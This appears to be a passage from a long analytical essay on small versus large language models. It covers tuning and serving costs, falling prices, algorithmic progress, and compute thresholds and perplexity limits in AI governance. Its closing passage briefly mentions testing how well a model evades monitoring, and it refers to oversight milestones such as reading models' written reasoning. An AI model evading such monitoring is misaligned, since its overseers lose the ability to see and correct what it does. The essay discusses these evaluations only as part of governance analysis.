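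Training data is harder to create when tasks vary. Preply could produce almost 190,000 similar examples and check much of their format with a program, whereas freelance projects have little in common and someone has to judge each result. Long tasks also require many correct decisions in a row. Even the best tuned model in Zhou and colleagues' experiment chose the right tools for only 41.5% of requests on its own training dataset, and an agent still has more work to do after choosing its tools.

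Small models can still do part of a long task. One of Rosenblat's examples is Terminus-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that does command-line work for a larger model without making the combined system less capable. The larger model decides what needs doing, and the small one can be trained for the command-line work because that work is similar enough each time.

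## What small models save in training and serving

On narrow tasks where a small tuned model is as accurate as a large one, the main reason to use the small model is its lower cost. Liu and colleagues calculated that T-Few, which tunes the 11-billion-parameter T0 on a few examples, uses less than a thousandth of GPT-3's compute per answer. The largest part of that saving comes from not reprocessing the examples for every question, and T0's smaller size accounts for a factor of 16. Tuning takes so little compute that whether it saves money usually depends on the cost of labelling and staff time.

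### Compute per answer

Across the datasets Liu and colleagues used, GPT-3's prompt held a median of 41 examples with 98 tokens each. The new question, with all its possible answers, took another 103 tokens. T-Few processes only the question. By the 2N rule, the two costs are

GPT-3: 2 × 175 billion × (41 × 98 + 103) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs,

T-Few: 11 billion × 103 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² FLOPs.

The second line has no factor of 2 because each token passes through only half of T0's parameters. The total difference is the product of three factors:

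| | GPT-3 | T-Few | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 4,121 | 103 | 40 |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 11 billion | 16 |
| FLOPs per parameter and token | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| FLOPs per answer | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹² | about 1,270 |

The figure for GPT-3 is too high because it assumes a prompt longer than GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. Liu and colleagues multiplied the median number of examples by their median length, but datasets with more examples in the prompt presumably have shorter ones. Processing a full prompt takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so GPT-3 would use about 630 times as many FLOPs as T-Few.

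GPT-3 also doesn't have to process the examples every time. A left-to-right model's computation on the examples doesn't depend on the question that follows, so a server can store and reuse the results. This removes the factor of 40 and leaves GPT-3 needing about 32 times as much compute as T-Few. Liu and colleagues say that even with caching, every GPT-3 model would need far more compute than T-Few. But by their own figures, the version with 6.7 billion parameters would need only about a fifth more. That version averaged 57.2% accuracy on the held-out datasets, 15 points below T-Few.

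Caching saves compute but takes up memory. For every token, GPT-3 stores two vectors of 12,288 numbers in each of its 96 layers, or 9.4 MB at four bytes per number. A full prompt takes about 19 GB, and every task needs its own cache. T-Few's learned vectors take 4.2 MB per task, so 10,000 tasks would need about as much disk space as T0. With T-Few, a server can also handle questions from different tasks in the same batch, because each question is multiplied only by the vectors for its own task.

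### The break-even point

Tuning is worthwhile once the savings per answer add up to the cost of adapting the model:

break-even number of answers = adaptation cost / (large model's cost per answer − small model's cost per answer).

T-Few trains for 1,000 steps, each on eight sequences of 103 tokens, which takes 3 × 11 billion × 1,000 × 8 × 103, or 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. GPT-3 uses about as much compute to produce 19 answers. If the examples in GPT-3's prompt are already cached, T-Few saves less compute per answer and needs about 780 answers to make up for its training. Either number is small for a business. Training took half an hour on one graphics card and cost about $2, by Liu and colleagues' estimate.

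People cost far more. Suppose a company wants a small model to sort its customers' emails. All of the following figures are assumptions:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 960 labelled emails, half for training and half for testing (two days at $200) | $400 |
| Ten days of an engineer's time at $600 | $6,000 |
| Twenty tuning runs at $2 | $40 |
| Total adaptation cost | $6,440 |
| Large model, per answer | $0.0020 |
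| Small model, per answer | $0.0002 |

Each answer saves $0.0018, so the company breaks even after 6,440 / 0.0018, or about 3.6 million emails. It would recover the cost of the tuning runs alone after 22,000. At 100,000 emails a day the project takes 36 days to pay off, but at 1,000 a day it takes almost ten years. If changing categories force the company to repeat the work every year, it needs about 9,800 emails a day to break even.

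Small differences in accuracy can matter more than any of this. If each mistake costs $1 to fix, one extra mistake per thousand emails cuts the saving per answer by $0.001 and raises the break-even point to about 8 million emails. Two extra mistakes per thousand make the small model more expensive at any volume. The labels may also cost much more than $400. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tuned model that picks out useful financial information. The model beat frontier models at a fraction of their cost, but it needed investment experts to label documents.

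### A classifier at Airbnb

Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe a system Airbnb uses to check content for violations of its transparent pricing rules before publication. The system makes thousands of checks a minute, and each has to finish within 200 milliseconds.

Airbnb's engineers tuned Google's Gemma4-E2B, which has 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of examples. Its F1 score on 10,000 test examples rose from 0.563 to 0.902, about the same as that of the best closed models. Half of its answers took 35 milliseconds or less. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically took about 900 milliseconds, which was too slow for this job regardless of price.

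At thousands of requests a minute, the two frontier models cost about a hundred times as much as the single graphics card that runs the tuned model. The card costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the frontier models are cheaper below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute.

This calculation includes the card's rental and the vendors' list prices, but not the cost of labelling or engineering. Labelling 200,000 examples by hand at one a minute would take one person over 400 working days. The approach is therefore most attractive to companies that already have labelled records or can use a larger model to produce the labels.

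The engineers also tried a longer prompt, a 2,700-word version with worked examples and common false alarms. It improved the closed text-generating models by one to three points and raised the cost of the frontier models by 20 to 40%, but the models fast enough for the job still scored far below the tuned model.

### Adaptation without training

When volume is too low to justify tuning a model, rewriting its prompt is cheaper and can still save money. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, rewrote the instructions for each model on simulated banking tasks, because the same prompt can make different models fail in different ways. One configuration also passed difficult situations to a larger model.

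The 7% figure covers all inference, including any calls to the larger model, but not the developer's time. Because the saving is already 93% of the large model's cost, an even cheaper model would hardly change the break-even point, which depends mainly on how long the instructions take to write. Nambiar's method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which is easier to get for bank transactions than for essays.

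*Inference-Time Distillation* describes a method that avoids both training and prompt writing. A large model does a small share of the tasks, and a program stores its solutions. For each step of a new task, the program finds similar stored steps and puts them in a cheaper model's prompt. The cheaper model generates several answers. The system uses their shared answer if they agree and otherwise calls the large model.

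On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, using stored solutions as in-context examples matched the large model's accuracy and cut the cost per task from $0.059 to $0.024. On AppWorld, where agents work with apps, it cut costs by a factor of 3.5 but kept only 79% of the large model's accuracy, so the cost per successful task fell by a factor of about 2.8. In-context learning works well here because the stored solutions are easy to replace when the task changes, although the model has to process them at every step.

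### Who pays for each stage

The company in the email example didn't pay to pretrain its small model. Someone did, and whether the small model saves money overall depends on which of these costs one counts:

| Cost | Who usually pays | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the small model | Its developer | Once | T5: about 3.6 × 10²² FLOPs |
| Training a larger teacher | The teacher's developer | Once, if at all | Inkling, the teacher of Inkling-Small |
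| Adapting to a task | The user | Once per task, and again when the task changes | T-Few: 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, plus labels and staff |
| Serving | The user, directly or through the price per token | For every answer | T-Few: 1.1 × 10¹² FLOPs |

T5's training compute, estimated from its 1.1 trillion training tokens, is about a ninth of GPT-3's and more than a million times the compute needed to tune T-Few once. If someone had to pretrain T5 just to replace a GPT-3 with cached examples, it would take about a billion answers for the compute saved to equal the compute used in pretraining. Releasing the parameters lets thousands of users share one pretraining run.

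The compute used between pretraining and tuning is easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues trained T-Few's vectors on T0's original tasks for 100,000 steps before tuning them on anything new. If those sequences were as short as the later ones, this took about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, 200 times as much as tuning for one task. The trained vectors can be reused for every later task, so this compute should be counted as the developer's.

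A teacher model's compute is harder to assign. If the developer would have built the teacher anyway, the small model's share is only the compute the teacher uses to produce or grade answers. If the developer built the teacher only to train the small model, the share also includes all of the teacher's training compute. A company that buys labels from a commercial model pays for some of that model's training through the price, but it can't tell how much.

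### Why heavy use favours smaller models trained for longer

Developers can shift costs between the first and last rows of the table. Touvron and colleagues argued for this when they trained LLaMA on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far to go. If a model with N parameters trains on D tokens and processes S tokens for its users, its lifetime compute is

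6ND + 2NS.

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the lowest loss at a fixed training compute, while Sardana and colleagues looked for the model size N and number of training tokens D that reach a fixed loss with the least lifetime compute. A smaller model uses less compute per token in both training and serving, but it has to train on more text to reach the same loss, which adds to the training compute. As the number of tokens served, S, grows, serving takes a larger share of lifetime compute and the best model becomes smaller.

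A developer who plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to send and receive 2 trillion tokens could use a 7-billion-parameter model instead. Serving the smaller model saves 2 × 6 billion × 2 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs. It needs longer training, which takes about 0.7 × 10²² more FLOPs, so the net saving is 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs, or 17% of the total for training and serving the larger model.

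Smaller models save more compute the more they are used. If a developer plans a 30-billion-parameter model and expects users to process 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is instead a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. It takes 29% more compute to train and 55% less to serve, or 28% less overall. If users process far fewer tokens than the model was trained on, the Chinchilla rule is still close to the best choice.

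This exchange has a limit. With the constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, a model smaller than about a tenth of the compute-optimal size could never reach the same loss, however long it trained. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters to study very long runs. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others kept improving up to 1,000 or until their runs ended.

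But when Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much the extra text would help. The savings of 17% and 28% are probably too optimistic, because they come from Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, which are also based on runs of ordinary length. A developer also has to predict demand before training starts.

A company that serves its own model pays for the longer training and also gets the savings in serving. When anyone can download the model, the developer still pays for the training, but most of the savings go to other people.

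### Inkling-Small and the meaning of "small"

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes one with 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. The larger Inkling has 975 billion, with 41 billion active.

Inkling-Small therefore has more parameters than GPT-3 but uses about a fifteenth of the compute per token. All its parameters have to be in memory, which takes 552 GB at two bytes per parameter, or seven 80 GB graphics cards. An ordinary 12-billion-parameter model needs 24 GB. A busy service can spread the cost of that memory over many users, but someone who asks a few questions a day still has to keep all the experts loaded.

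The two Inklings perform about equally well overall, with some large exceptions. The table gives their scores and the average number of tokens they generated per task. GDPval-AA compares models on professional work and gives higher ratings to those that win more comparisons. τ³-Banking tests customer service at a bank.

| Test | Inkling-Small | Inkling | Tokens, Inkling-Small | Tokens, Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
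| GDPval-AA (rating) | 1,269 | 1,238 | 23,000 | 28,600 |
| τ³-Banking | 15.5% | 23.7% | 5,100 | 8,400 |

Thinking Machines Lab estimates compute per task as 2 × active parameters × tokens written. By this measure, Inkling-Small uses less than a quarter of Inkling's compute on GDPval-AA and gets a slightly better result. In the banking test it uses less than a fifth of the compute but solves only two thirds as many tasks. That is still just over a quarter of Inkling's compute per solved task, though this comparison ignores any harm from failed tasks. The estimate also leaves out the tokens the model reads, which can account for a large share of an agent's compute.

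On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, Inkling-Small scores 31.6% and Inkling 29.7%. Inkling still recalls more facts and does so more accurately, which fits Li's finding that factual recall follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number in use.

Inkling-Small's success is only partly due to training by a larger model. Its developers used Inkling as a teacher for an early version, through on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own answers and the larger one grades them token by token. They had also improved the mixture of training text and the training methods since starting on Inkling, and they added two weeks of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. A new Inkling with the same improvements might again be well ahead of Inkling-Small.

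### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

The price buyers pay for a given level of model performance has fallen quickly. The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost falls by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

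Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% two years later. It is also uneven. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), costs on the FrontierMath benchmark hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Epoch AI earlier estimated a decline of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes about 3-fold to better algorithms. The rest comes from cheaper hardware and competition, so falling prices don't directly measure how much models have shrunk.

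*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a different method and finds a much slower decline. It estimates the price per token at constant quality from 21,024 list prices and a capability score based on 64 benchmarks. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 59%, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. Existing models hardly got cheaper, and buyers gained because new models were better than older ones at a similar price.

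The two studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the cost of a whole answer for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu averages the price per token over all the models on sale, so a model that needs fewer tokens for the same answer doesn't appear cheaper. Zhu also found no clear decline in the cost per completed task, but had data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options, too few to contradict the 13-fold figure.

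*Tiered Super-Moore’s Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Prices of the most capable models show no clear trend, because reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much on average as others. A company that always buys the best model may therefore see no savings.

Falling prices for large models can keep a company from recovering the cost of tuning a small one. The company with 1,000 emails a day would pay $730 a year for the large model at today's assumed price. If that price fell 13-fold a year, all its future bills would total 730 / ln 13, or about $285. Even at Zhu's slower rate, they would total about $1,430, far less than the $6,440 it costs to adapt the small model. A company with 100,000 emails a day would save so much in the first weeks that a 13-fold annual decline would only delay break-even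 from 36 days to about 42.

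## What this means for forecasts and rules based on compute

Many forecasts of AI progress, and several laws, use training compute as a stand-in for ability. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's abilities follow from its training compute.
2. Training compute grows steadily enough to project.
3. A forecaster can therefore estimate when an ability will arrive, and a legislature can choose an amount of compute above which a model needs oversight.

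Suppose an ability appears at 10²⁷ FLOPs and the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ (both numbers are invented). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. At that rate, compute grows a hundredfold in 3.3 years, so the forecast is that the ability will appear then.

The small-model results weaken the first step, though less than parameter counts suggest. ALBERT has 1/785 as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it took about a third as much compute. The results still show that one pretrained model can get very different scores depending on how people use it. A forecaster could allow for this with a correction factor if the factor were the same for every task.

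### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed such a factor. Take a model with training compute C and measure its score with some technique, such as examples in the prompt. Then estimate the compute C′ that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

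CEG = C′ / C.

If a technique has a gain of 5, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs performs like one trained with 10²⁵. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published scores. The eight GPT-3 models are useful for estimating how much compute examples are worth, because their training compute rises in proportion to their size. On SuperGLUE, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter model without them, so adding examples raised the score more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did.

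Even this number depends heavily on which models are compared and on one task score. The 1.3-billion-parameter version with 32 examples also beats the largest version without examples, by 60.0 to 58.2, which would make the gain at least 135. But the largest model's zero-shot average includes a score of zero on WiC, where guessing gives 50. If it had scored 50, its average would be 64.5, and the smallest model to beat it would have 13 billion parameters, for a gain of about 13.

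The gains also vary widely between tasks:

| Technique | Large gain | Little or no gain |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 (SuperGLUE) | About 2 (questions about everyday physics) |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Above 20 (facts, mathematics, dates) | About 1 (translation) |
| Retrieving similar text | 43 (predicting Wikipedia text) | About 1 (last word of a passage) |
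| InstructGPT's training on human preferences | Above 3,900 (following instructions) | 1 (many language benchmarks) |

Most of the large figures are minimums, because a small model that beats the biggest one available shows only that the gain is at least the ratio between them. Davidson and colleagues warn against reading a gain of 5 as equal to five times the compute in general, since more pretraining improves performance on almost every task and a tool such as a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

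### The same calculation with parameters

A version for parameter counts is the ratio N′/N, where N is the size of the small model and N′ is the size of the GPT-3 model that gets the same score with examples in its prompt. The table gives this ratio for PET on SuperGLUE and for the fine-tuned 800-million-parameter T5 on two other tests. Where a score falls between those of two GPT-3 models, N′ is interpolated on a logarithmic scale.

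| Test | Small model | Score | GPT-3 model with the same score (N′) | N′ / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | ALBERT with PET, 32 examples | 74.1 | Over 175 billion | Over 785 |
| BoolQ | T5, 32 examples | 65.0 | About 1.4 billion | 1.8 |
| BoolQ | T5, 512 examples | 82.5 | Over 175 billion | Over 200 |
| TriviaQA | T5, 32 examples | 12.0 | About 0.22 billion | 0.27 |
| TriviaQA | T5, 512 examples | 12.1 | About 0.22 billion | 0.27 |

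The four T5 rows involve the same pretrained model and method, but no single size multiplier can describe the results on both BoolQ and TriviaQA. T5 performs like a model more than 200 times its size on BoolQ, which supplies a passage, once it has 512 examples. On TriviaQA, which doesn't, it performs like a model about a quarter of its size, and the extra examples make no difference. The GPT-3 version nearest to T5 in size, with 760 million parameters, scores 26.5 on TriviaQA.

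The two families also differ in their pretraining, so a factor below 1 does not mean that fine-tuning harmed T5. The same difference inflates ALBERT's factor in the first row, which falls from over 785 to a little over 3 when measured in training compute.

XLNet gives a cleaner estimate because Schick and Schütze tested it both with prompts and with PET. On RTE, PET raised it from the level of the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 to that of the 13-billion-parameter version, equivalent to about a 37-fold increase in parameters. On CB, PET raised it from the same starting level to above the largest GPT-3, equivalent to at least a 500-fold increase. The multiplier therefore varies widely even between two entailment tasks, though CB's development set has only 56 questions.

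### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Forecasters usually handle better methods in another way, by treating them as a steady trend. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this trend for pretraining from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula but let parameters and text become more effective each year:

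N_eff = N e^(a(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates fitted to the data. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up. If T_N and T_D are the times in which effective parameters and effective text double, effective compute doubles in

T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D).

For example, doubling times of 24 and 12 months would combine to 8 months. That happens to be close to the actual estimate that the compute needed for a given loss has halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

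If the compute needed halves every 8 months, efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year. Combined with 4.1-fold annual growth in compute, this makes effective compute grow 11.6-fold a year, so the ability would arrive in 1.9 years instead of 3.3. The ends of the interval for the halving time give 1.5 and 2.3 years. A new technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would bring the date forward by another eight months, but only on tasks where it has that gain.

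Extended over nine years, the trend implies that better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they never observed a gain of that size in their data. They also write that their work does not provide compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. They attribute most of the improvement to larger models and more text, and only 5 to 40% to better algorithms.

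### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by removing or replacing improvements in a small modern language model, such as the activation function and the optimiser, one at a time. Most gave less than a 2-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because they overlap.

They then compared models of different sizes and found that one change, the 2017 switch from LSTMs to transformers, became more valuable with scale. LSTMs read a text token by token and keep a running memory. Transformers are the design behind all the models discussed so far. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

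A gap of this kind follows when loss falls at different rates. Suppose that, above the unavoidable minimum, the old method's loss falls as C^(−p) and the new method's as C^(−q), with q larger than p. The compute-equivalent gain then grows as

CEG ∝ C^(1 − p/q).

If p is three quarters of q (an invented ratio), every 10,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10. If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale, as Ho and colleagues assume in their main model.

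Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers give a 352-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute of a notable 2023 model. Dividing compute between parameters and text by the Chinchilla rule multiplies this by 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale multiply it by another 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360. Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, a decade of algorithmic progress may give only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

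These totals are rough. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated over several orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slopes would change the result considerably. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. The LSTM experiments nevertheless suggest, like the Chinchilla result, that an improvement can matter more at larger scales. The Chinchilla result makes little difference at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues studied but a large difference for GPT-3.

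"Scale" here means training compute, not parameter count. ALBERT has only 223 million parameters, but by the earlier estimate its training took about seven times the compute of that 2023 reference model, so it could benefit from everything that works only at scale. The finding is therefore consistent with good results from small models that trained for a long time, but it is evidence against expecting a model trained with little compute to catch up through better methods alone.

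For forecasters, this means that trends in methods and compute are linked. If chip supply or regulation stopped compute from growing, the measured rate of algorithmic progress might fall too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this idea to forecasts in which AI systems take over research on algorithms. In one version of its model, better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough training compute to use them, so a sudden advance in research would not produce an equally large gain in ability.

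The estimated rate of efficiency gains also depends on the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' projections, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models gains 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs. The same series stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its annual gain over them is zero.

### Large models gain from the same techniques

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the main argument that large training runs still matter. It describes two effects of better methods and cheaper hardware. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it. The performance effect raises the performance that any given budget can buy, including the largest budgets. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but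 by then the companies with the most compute were building better systems.

On this account, the companies that spend most on compute still reach new abilities first, and others reach them later. The falling price of a given level of performance is an example of the access effect. The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index shows that the frontier is also advancing. If many gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, large developers also benefit more from each new method than small ones do.

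The reply is weaker on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues mention handwritten digits, which classifiers have read with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, leaving little room for anyone to do much better. Sorting bank queries and marking grammar points are probably similar, which would explain why a 2-billion-parameter model comes so close to a 9-billion one after tuning. It is also uncertain how much any one technique improves a large model. Schick and Schütze could not apply PET to GPT-3, and Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning's advantage on unfamiliar data had disappeared at 30 billion parameters.

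The largest developers are likely to encounter dangerous abilities first, which is a reason to watch the largest training runs. A few years later, many more people can train a model with the same abilities, and a rule aimed at the largest runs does not prevent this.

### Compute thresholds in law

As enacted, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

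GPT-3's training compute was 1/32 of the European threshold and 1/318 of the Californian one, so neither GPT-3 nor ALBERT, the two models in the 2020 comparison, would have come near either threshold. Including fine-tuning makes almost no difference, since PET and T-Few add far less than a thousandth to the total. Still, compute is a much better basis for a rule than parameter count, which differs by nearly three orders of magnitude between ALBERT and GPT-3 even though their training compute was similar.

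Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's description of fixed thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It also lists three ways a model below a threshold can become as capable as one above it: more computation while answering, distillation from a larger model, and fine-tuning.

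The evidence on small models supports all three, though fine-tuning helped mainly on narrow tasks, and extra computation helped mainly on problems that a model could already solve some of the time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) similarly cautions that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the inference compute might be unable to use most of it. Adding inference compute to the threshold would cause a different problem, because whether a model exceeded the threshold would depend on how each customer used it.

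A fixed threshold also weakens over time. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOPs will take 10²⁴ about 27 months later. The number of models above the threshold also grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOPs by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A regulator would want to lower the threshold because the same abilities take less compute, but raise it because more models exceed it.

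In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute is an imperfect measure but defend it as one tool among many. Compute is meant to identify models that deserve a closer look, and tests of what those models can do come afterwards. It suits this first step because developers can calculate it and regulators can check it more easily than most other measures. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes thresholds as a way to select models for evaluations, reporting duties and incident monitoring.

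This is a good answer to most of the small-model results. A restaurant-review classifier doesn't need to be regulated like GPT-3 just because it matches GPT-3 on that one task. The filter is less reliable for dangerous narrow abilities, since narrow abilities improve most from tuning that takes little compute. For such cases, Davidson and colleagues suggest starting precautions below the hazardous level of ability, which leaves a safety buffer for later improvements.

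Heim and Koessler also see promise in effective compute, which multiplies training compute by a factor to account for better methods. That factor would have to vary with scale for pretraining and with the task for techniques applied afterwards.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that does not depend on compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is another way of expressing the pretraining loss. If pₜ is the probability a model gives to the correct token at position t, then over T tokens

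log-perplexity = −(1/T) Σ ln pₜ,

and perplexity is e raised to this number. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is almost the same figure. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

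A limit based on perplexity avoids one weakness of compute thresholds, which don't account for better methods that lower the loss a given amount of compute can reach. Experiments by Du, Zeng and colleagues also support using perplexity, since models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. Even a forecaster who had chosen the right measure would have greatly underestimated the recent fall by extending the old trend.

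Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss to set a limit. The first is that loss covers only pretraining and misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. The table gives some of Kaplan's figures, as reported in a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is a general index of ability.

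| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 is much more capable than GPT-4o at practically the same loss, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between came after pretraining. A perplexity limit set in 2023 could have left most of that progress unrestricted.

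The second drawback Kaplan names is that developers can change a model's measured perplexity by changing the mix of training text or the format of the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

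Log-perplexities from different companies are also hard to compare, even if no one cheats. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. If the first model treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens with a probability of one half each, its average is 0.69, which looks much better even though both models predict the word equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide a shared test set.

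The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would give developers an incentive to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this worry, because unused methods could leak, or could produce a sudden jump in capabilities once someone lifted or broke the limit. They still favour the proposal, since even a temporary delay would allow more time, but they would prefer that it also limit research into better pretraining methods.

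Anthropic would combine several measures, including a model's overall ability, how well it evades monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Such tests can detect gains from reinforcement learning, but their results depend on how testers use the model, as the gap between ALBERT's scores with PET and with ordinary fine-tuning showed. A limit on measured ability would therefore have to specify how hard testers must try to bring out that ability.
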